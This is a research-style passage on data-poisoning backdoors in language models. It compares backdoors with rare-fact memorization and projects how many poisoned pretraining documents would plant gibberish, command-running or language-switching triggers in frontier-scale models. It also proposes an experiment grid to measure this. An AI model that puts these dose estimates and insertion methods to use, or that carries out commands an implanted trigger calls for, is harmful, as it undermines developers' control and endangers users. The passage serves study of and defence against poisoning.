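The result depended on how much of the biography the researchers supplied. When they supplied everything except one detail, the 8B model trained on exact copies chose the right detail 100% of the time, and the 8B model trained on rewordings did so 89% of the time. When they supplied only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings did better on biographies that had appeared many times. Rewordings made the information easier to retrieve from a short cue, although exact copies gave the model a better memory of the text. In some tests only the 8B model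 showed this gain, since the 1B model trained on rewordings could not write out the details from the name.

A backdoor test is more like the second kind of question, because the trigger is a short cue in unfamiliar surroundings. Variety should therefore matter more for a backdoor than for reciting a text, and it may matter more in larger models. This would give larger models an advantage that measures of verbatim memorization don't detect.

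Training on varied wordings does not always help a model. Both models had read reworded versions of the multiple-choice test questions, yet they answered the originals no better than chance. Rewording may have worked better for the biographies because they kept a constant cue. The researchers checked that every reworded biography preserved all the personal details, whereas rewording a question can change the very words that would identify it. A poisoned document with a fixed trigger also keeps a constant cue. If the trigger changed form each time, variety might not help, or the model might have to learn something more general.

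A second comparison comes from belief implantation. Slocum and colleagues trained models on either diverse documents or rewordings of one description of a false claim. Models trained on the diverse documents used the claim much better in new situations, and the researchers identify diversity as a key reason the technique works. Unlike a rewording, a new kind of document also changes the setting in which the claim matters. An agent has to recognize its trigger in new settings, so varying the kind of document is probably more important for the command backdoor than varying the wording.

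But too much generalization would be a defect in a backdoor. Slocum and colleagues had to mask a marker at the start of each document and mix in ordinary web text, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the false claim when asked unrelated questions. In the poisoning experiment, clean pretraining text greatly outnumbered the poison, which may have helped keep the command tied to its trigger. This is another way clean data could make a backdoor more specific to its trigger while also diluting the poison.

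### Where the comparison with rare facts fails

The gibberish and command backdoors resemble rare facts in different ways, and for some properties there is no evidence at all.

| Property of rare facts | Gibberish backdoor | Command backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred exposures can be enough | yes | not in any run so far |
| Larger models learn more from the same data | weak evidence | yes |
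| Statements alone can teach it | not tested | yes |
| Varied wording makes it easier to recall | not tested | not tested |
| The model can report it when asked | not tested | not tested |

The fixed count and the strongest evidence for fact-like storage therefore come from different backdoors. A model learned the command backdoor's trigger from statements, but learning it took far more exposures than learning a rare fact normally does. The gibberish backdoor needed few exposures, but models learned it only from examples. To test whether a fixed count and fact-like storage can occur in the same backdoor, researchers could train the same small models on statements and demonstrations of a harmless version of each behavior, with equal counts and variety.

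The last row of the table needs a different kind of test. Hu and colleagues measured general ability and attack success, but did not ask the agents what the trigger meant. Researchers could do this with the methods that Slocum and colleagues use for false beliefs. They could ask an open question about the trigger, or check whether the link affects the agent's answers to questions that involve it only indirectly. They could also train a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to check whether the model represents the stated link as it represents true statements. An agent that ran the command but failed all these tests would have learned something closer to a habit than a fact. Passing these tests would be harder to interpret if the poisoned documents had stated the link, since the agent might have learned the statement and the response separately.

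The two triggers also differed in a way that the comparison with facts does not predict. In the 4B model, the rare string succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for ordinary paths. If each link were an isolated pair in memory, the rare string should have worked better, because clean text contains almost nothing that could interfere with it. Its placement did not cause the low rate, since putting it at a random point in the request gave a similar 12.5%.

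A more likely cause is the difference between the two sets of prompts. The prompts with ordinary paths asked for work in which the implanted command could seem a reasonable step. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any in which such a command would be natural, so the backdoor had to override a clear request for something else. A question about a birthplace, by contrast, asks for what the model has stored. A rare trigger may face little competition during training but a great deal from the prompt's request when the model has to act. The gibberish test had much less of this competition from the prompt because the model was given texts to continue, with no request in them.

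## What each explanation predicts for frontier models

Pretraining experiments with only a few hundred poisoned documents have used models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond that range, the four explanations predict different results, and the size of the difference depends on whether the model grows or only its training set does. An example of the first is a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which keeps the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. An example of the second is a model with only 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

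The projections below extrapolate from the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained, which learned the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents among 260 billion tokens. No experiment has tested these projections, and the researchers who measured the exponents did not make them.

### The arithmetic for the two cases

In the formula for the required count, the constant c cancels when one compares two models with the same backdoor and similar training:

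n* = 250 × (D / 260 billion)^b ÷ (N / 13 billion)^a

For the trillion-parameter model, both ratios are 76.9. For the 8B model, the data ratio is 57.7 and the size ratio is 0.615. The threshold-frequency law sets b to 1 and a to either 1.152, the slope that Gu and colleagues measured, or 1.283, the slope that their theory predicts. This gives

trillion-parameter model: 250 × 76.9 ÷ 76.9^1.152 ≈ 129, or 250 × 76.9 ÷ 76.9^1.283 ≈ 73

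8B model: 250 × 57.7 ÷ 0.615^1.152 ≈ 25,000, or 250 × 57.7 ÷ 0.615^1.283 ≈ 27,000

| Explanation | a | b | Trillion-parameter model | 8B model on 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only exposures count | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Size helps and data does not dilute | 0.3 | 0 | 68 | 290 |
| Faster memorization offsets dilution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 | 2,400 |
| Threshold frequency | 1.152 to 1.283 | 1 | 73 to 129 | 25,000 to 27,000 |
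| General rule | not specified | not specified | no number | no number |

The exponent of 0.3 in the second row is about the largest that is consistent with the main poisoning comparison without dilution. The two exponents of 0.5 are only illustrative. When a and b are equal, the count depends only on tokens per parameter, so the 8B model needs (1,875 / 20)^0.5, or 9.7, times as many documents as a Chinchilla-optimal model. The runs with half and double the data are consistent with b as high as about 0.66, which would raise the count to about 5,000.

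The starting count of 250 is an upper bound, and it is too high for the threshold law. If the 13B model needed 250 documents, the same law would require 400 to 600 for the 600M model, but that model learned the backdoor from 250. Assuming instead that the 600M model needed 250 lowers the projections to 31 to 81 documents for the trillion-parameter model and 11,000 to 16,000 for the 8B model. The 8B projection is still at least 40 times the exposure-only prediction.

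### Why heavily trained small models are the better test

Any explanation that fits the main comparison must predict a fairly modest change at larger Chinchilla-optimal sizes. If the exponents stay constant, the limits on b − a put the count for the trillion-parameter model between about 27 and 910. A larger Chinchilla-optimal run would narrow this range but could not show whether the effects of size and dilution cancel out.

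This cancellation does not occur for the 8B model. That model is only slightly smaller than the 13B model but has a training set 58 times as large, so its required count depends almost entirely on b. An error in a therefore matters much less. Raising a by 0.1 lowers the trillion-parameter projection by about a third but raises the 8B projection by only 5%.

The 8B run would also need only about 1/170 as much compute as the trillion-parameter run, since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If 250 documents worked in the 8B model, it would be hard to defend either substantial dilution or a threshold near the projected one. If they failed, researchers would still need to test higher counts to tell whether the attack requires 2,400 documents or 25,000.

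The runs on half and double the data conflict with the simple threshold law, but in longer training the number of documents needed could still depend on a minimum frequency instead of a minimum number of exposures. The 250 documents for the 13B model would then reflect the minimum number of exposures, and the 25,000 to 27,000 projected for the 8B model would be an upper limit. Applying the same two slopes to the biographies that Gu and colleagues' 410M model learned gives a lower estimate of one appearance every 11 to 16 billion tokens for an 8B model, or about 900 to 1,400 documents in 15 trillion tokens. The trillion-parameter model would need fewer than ten documents to reach the minimum frequency, so the minimum number of exposures would determine the count.

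Forgetting could also make b rise with training length. If the effect of each exposure fades over about 21 tokens per parameter, as the rough calculation from the Hubble runs suggested, the required count stays at 250 in the trillion-parameter model but rises to about 14,000 in the 8B model. So a small b in a model trained near the Chinchilla ratio doesn't guarantee a small b in one trained on many more tokens per parameter.

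### Why the rule-learning view gives no number

On this view, the count should stay constant in both cases if large and small models have similar sets of simple rules available to them during training. But nobody has measured the effective number of available rules for a large language model, so the learning-theory bounds give no figure, and the single-neuron theory has no term for model size.

The number of poisoned documents required may also depend on what the model can already do. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a pretraining backdoor that switches a model's output to French, and discusses the conclusion that such a trigger requires the model to already be competent in the target language. If so, poisoned documents that arrive before the model can write French may contribute little. A heavily trained model could learn French early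 in its run, so that most of the poisoned documents arrive afterward. This would lower the required number, but the rule-learning view doesn't predict by how much. The gibberish backdoor needs less prior ability, so the number it requires may scale differently.

### Published models on this scale

The 8B case matches the published size and token count of Llama 3.1 8B. Some smaller models are trained on far more tokens per parameter. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) lists training figures for several open-weight models and describes three new ones, with 1.5B, 8B and 24B parameters. The table applies the same formula to dense models from 2024 and 2025. An exposure-only account predicts 250 documents in every row.

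| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Count if a and b are both 0.5 | Count under the threshold law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 24B | 2 trillion | 83 | 510 | 880 to 950 |
| Gaperon 8B | 4 trillion | 500 | 1,250 | 6,700 to 7,200 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2,400 | 25,000 to 27,000 |
| Gaperon 1.5B | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 2,500 | 35,000 to 46,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 12,000 | 6,100 | 208,000 to 276,000 |
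| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 trillion | 21,200 | 8,100 | 361,000 to 471,000 |

The disagreement matters for small models as well as the largest ones. For Qwen3 1.7B, the predictions differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

The three Gaperon models also provide the closest existing test. Godey and colleagues planted two harmless backdoors in each model, one that switches the output from English to French and another that switches it to German. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned samples spread through pretraining, and the model saw each sample once. The triggers produced the following results on 1,000 new documents.

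| Model | French trigger | German trigger | Average gap between samples for one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% | 117 million tokens |
| Gaperon 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% | 156 million tokens |
| Gaperon 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% | 78 million tokens |

Backdoors can therefore form in models trained on trillions of tokens, including one with 24 billion parameters. But the fixed number of poisoned documents was about 100 times as high as in the 13B gibberish run, and the gaps between them were much shorter than the 1.04-billion-token gaps in that run. The 13B run apparently remains the largest pretraining test with only a few hundred poisoned documents.

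The results don't rule out any of the explanations. The count of 25,600 exceeds nearly every projection for these models in the earlier table. The one exception, the threshold law's projection of 35,000 to 46,000 for the 1.5B model, falls to between 14,000 and 22,000 with other starting counts consistent with the law. The gibberish count may also be the wrong starting point for a language switch. The larger models' higher success can't be attributed to size alone because learning rates also differed, starting at 0.0003 for the 1.5B model and 0.00002 for the 24B model.

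These models may still be useful for comparing backdoors with facts. Godey and colleagues also inserted 130 invented knowledge entries from the dataset of Chang and colleagues, but left analyzing them for later work. Without any new pretraining, researchers could track the facts and triggers through saved versions of the models to see whether both strengthen and fade at similar rates. They could not learn how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires this way, because each trigger has only one poison count.

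### What makes extrapolation unsafe

The threshold slopes come from models far smaller than a trillion parameters, and even a short extrapolation can fail. Gu and colleagues measured how long a 70M model had to train to recall 40% of a set of biographies. They fitted a power law to runs in which biographies made up at least 30% of the data, then extended it to 25%. The model needed more than 2.9 times as much training as the power law predicted, and more than twice as much as an exponential curve predicted. The extrapolation in the 8B case is much longer, covering a 58-fold change in the amount of data.

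An exponent can also depend on the ratio between model size and data. Halder and colleagues derived how poison damages clean performance in a simplified regression model where rare examples carry much of the useful information. If the number of dimensions stays in fixed proportion to the number of samples, the damage grows as

(poison rate)^(q / (q + 2)),

where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. If samples first become far more plentiful than dimensions, the exponent changes to 2 − 2/q. For q = 3, the two exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. Their simulations show a transition between the two regimes. The result doesn't concern backdoors, but it is a concrete example of an exponent that would be wrong if someone measured it near the Chinchilla ratio and applied it to a heavily trained model.

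Fitted formulas for attack success have a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues found theirs with a program that searches for simple equations, and they caution that changing the range of data or the allowed mathematical operations can produce a different equation. Their Pythia formula has no dataset term, but it was fitted to short runs and may not hold for training on trillions of tokens.

Even N is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because a router selects only a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. A model might have a trillion parameters in total but use only 50 billion for any one token. If trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would have 20 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter.

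| Value used for N | Only exposures count | a and b both 0.5 | Threshold law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion total | 250 | 250 | 73 to 129 |
| 50 billion active | 250 | 1,100 | 3,400 to 4,100 |

In a mixture-of-experts model, total size seems the better guide to the threshold if storage capacity sets it, but active size may matter more for how much the model learns from each exposure. Routing could also affect the threshold. If the router always sends the trigger to the same experts, they receive all the relevant exposures, but if its choice depends on the surrounding text, each expert may receive only some of them. The fixed-count experiments used dense models, so they provide no evidence about the effect of routing.

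Batch size changes how strongly a poisoned document influences an update. A 1,680-token document makes up about 0.2% of a 786,000-token batch, the size Hu and colleagues used, but only about 0.003% of a 50-million-token batch. Counting poisoned updates would not reveal this difference, and Adam may only partly compensate for it.

By contrast, training on the same corpus four times gives 1,000 exposures to 250 poisoned documents. If only the number of exposures matters, about 63 distinct documents would then be enough. Repeating the clean text also lengthens training without adding new material. A forecast must therefore specify whether it counts distinct documents, exposures or updates.

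Later training makes the deployed model's behavior harder to predict. In the agent experiments, larger models showed the backdoor more often after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found a different trend for poison that made a model favor one entity over another. The effect in the pretrained models was fairly stable across sizes, but the share that survived instruction tuning fell from about 40% in a 65M model to less than 15% in models of 709M and 1.3B parameters. The results don't directly conflict, because that test measured a preference and not a triggered action, but they make it unsafe to assume that larger models always retain more poison.

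Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success rose from 0.6B to 4B parameters without leveling off. They also note that developers increasingly follow pretraining with a midtraining phase that gives more weight to high-quality data. Nobody knows how this affects the persistence of poison. If that data contained no poisoned documents, the backdoor would have to survive a long final stretch of training without exposures, and experiments with evenly spaced poison would represent the run poorly.

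### The decisive experiment

To separate the effect of model size from that of dilution, researchers could extend the single-size experiment for measuring b to a grid of model sizes and training sets. A manageable version would train models of 0.5B, 2B and 8B parameters on 40, 160 and 640 billion tokens each, using only new text. The nine combinations would range from 5 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. If the 2B model needed 200 documents on 40 billion tokens, the explanations would predict these counts for other parts of the grid.

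| Explanation | 8B on 40 billion | 8B on 640 billion | 0.5B on 640 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only exposures count | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Size helps and data does not dilute (a = 0.3) | 130 | 130 | 300 |
| Faster memorization offsets dilution (both 0.5) | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Threshold frequency (a = 1.152) | 41 | 650 | 15,800 |

If neighboring counts again differed by a factor of 1.4, twenty counts would run from 30 to about 18,000. That spacing, with 16-fold ranges of model size and data, would limit the uncertainty in each exponent to roughly 0.12, apart from random variation between runs.

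One model can be used to test all twenty counts if each count is assigned to a separate harmless backdoor. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) showed that experiments can be combined this way. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a single training run of 210 billion tokens for ten experiments, including invented facts, memorization tests and backdoors, and repeated the design in models of up to 2.7B parameters. The changes affected 1.8% of the training data but had little effect on general performance. The proposed backdoors would need about 63,000 documents. At 500 tokens per document, these and an equal amount of text for matched facts would make up about 0.16% of the smallest corpus.

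The backdoors should have different responses that are similarly hard to learn. If all twenty produced gibberish, the model could learn to write gibberish from the most frequent backdoor and would then only need to connect the other triggers to it. This would make the rare backdoors appear easier to learn than they would be alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a way to check for such interactions in short continued-pretraining runs before full training. A few models should also contain only the gibberish backdoor, so that their results can be compared with the original experiment.

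Each backdoor and its matched rare fact should have the same count, length and amount of information. For example, each trigger could be paired with one of 64 harmless words, and each invented person with one of 64 birthplaces, so either association would contain six bits. The person's name should be as unusual as the trigger, because Bordt and Pawelczyk found that strings of rare tokens were easier to memorize than ordinary random strings. Otherwise, a difference between facts and backdoors might only reflect how rare their cues are.

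Wei and colleagues' insertion method would keep the comparison clean. They inserted each text whole between two ordinary documents, put at most one in any training sequence, and kept the other data in nearly the same order. The experiment should also fix the batch size and learning-rate schedule across the grid, then vary them in a few extra runs, since developers often change both as models grow.

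Researchers could measure success continuously, for example by the rise in the correct response's log probability, then calculate the count required for several levels of success and check whether the exponents depend on the level. A continuous measure would still show a real threshold, since Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden transitions in loss as in accuracy. The measure should use the model's output rather than a classifier that looks for the response in the model's internal activity, because classifiers trained to identify language failed to detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers in the French backdoor.

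If larger models needed fewer exposures to learn the facts but not the backdoors, faster memorization could not explain the fixed count. If both counts fell with model size and rose with the amount of data at similar rates, the cancellation would be real and would extend beyond backdoors. If neither count changed, the dilution seen in Hubble would probably be specific to longer texts or to its measures of memorization.

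At the Hubble project's compute rate, the full grid would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with the 164,000 that Godey and colleagues used for their 8B model alone. The three 0.5B runs would take only about 5% of the grid's total, so they are the natural place to start. As training data increases from 40 to 640 billion tokens, the required count would stay the same if only exposures matter, grow fourfold if b is 0.5, and grow sixteenfold if the threshold law holds.
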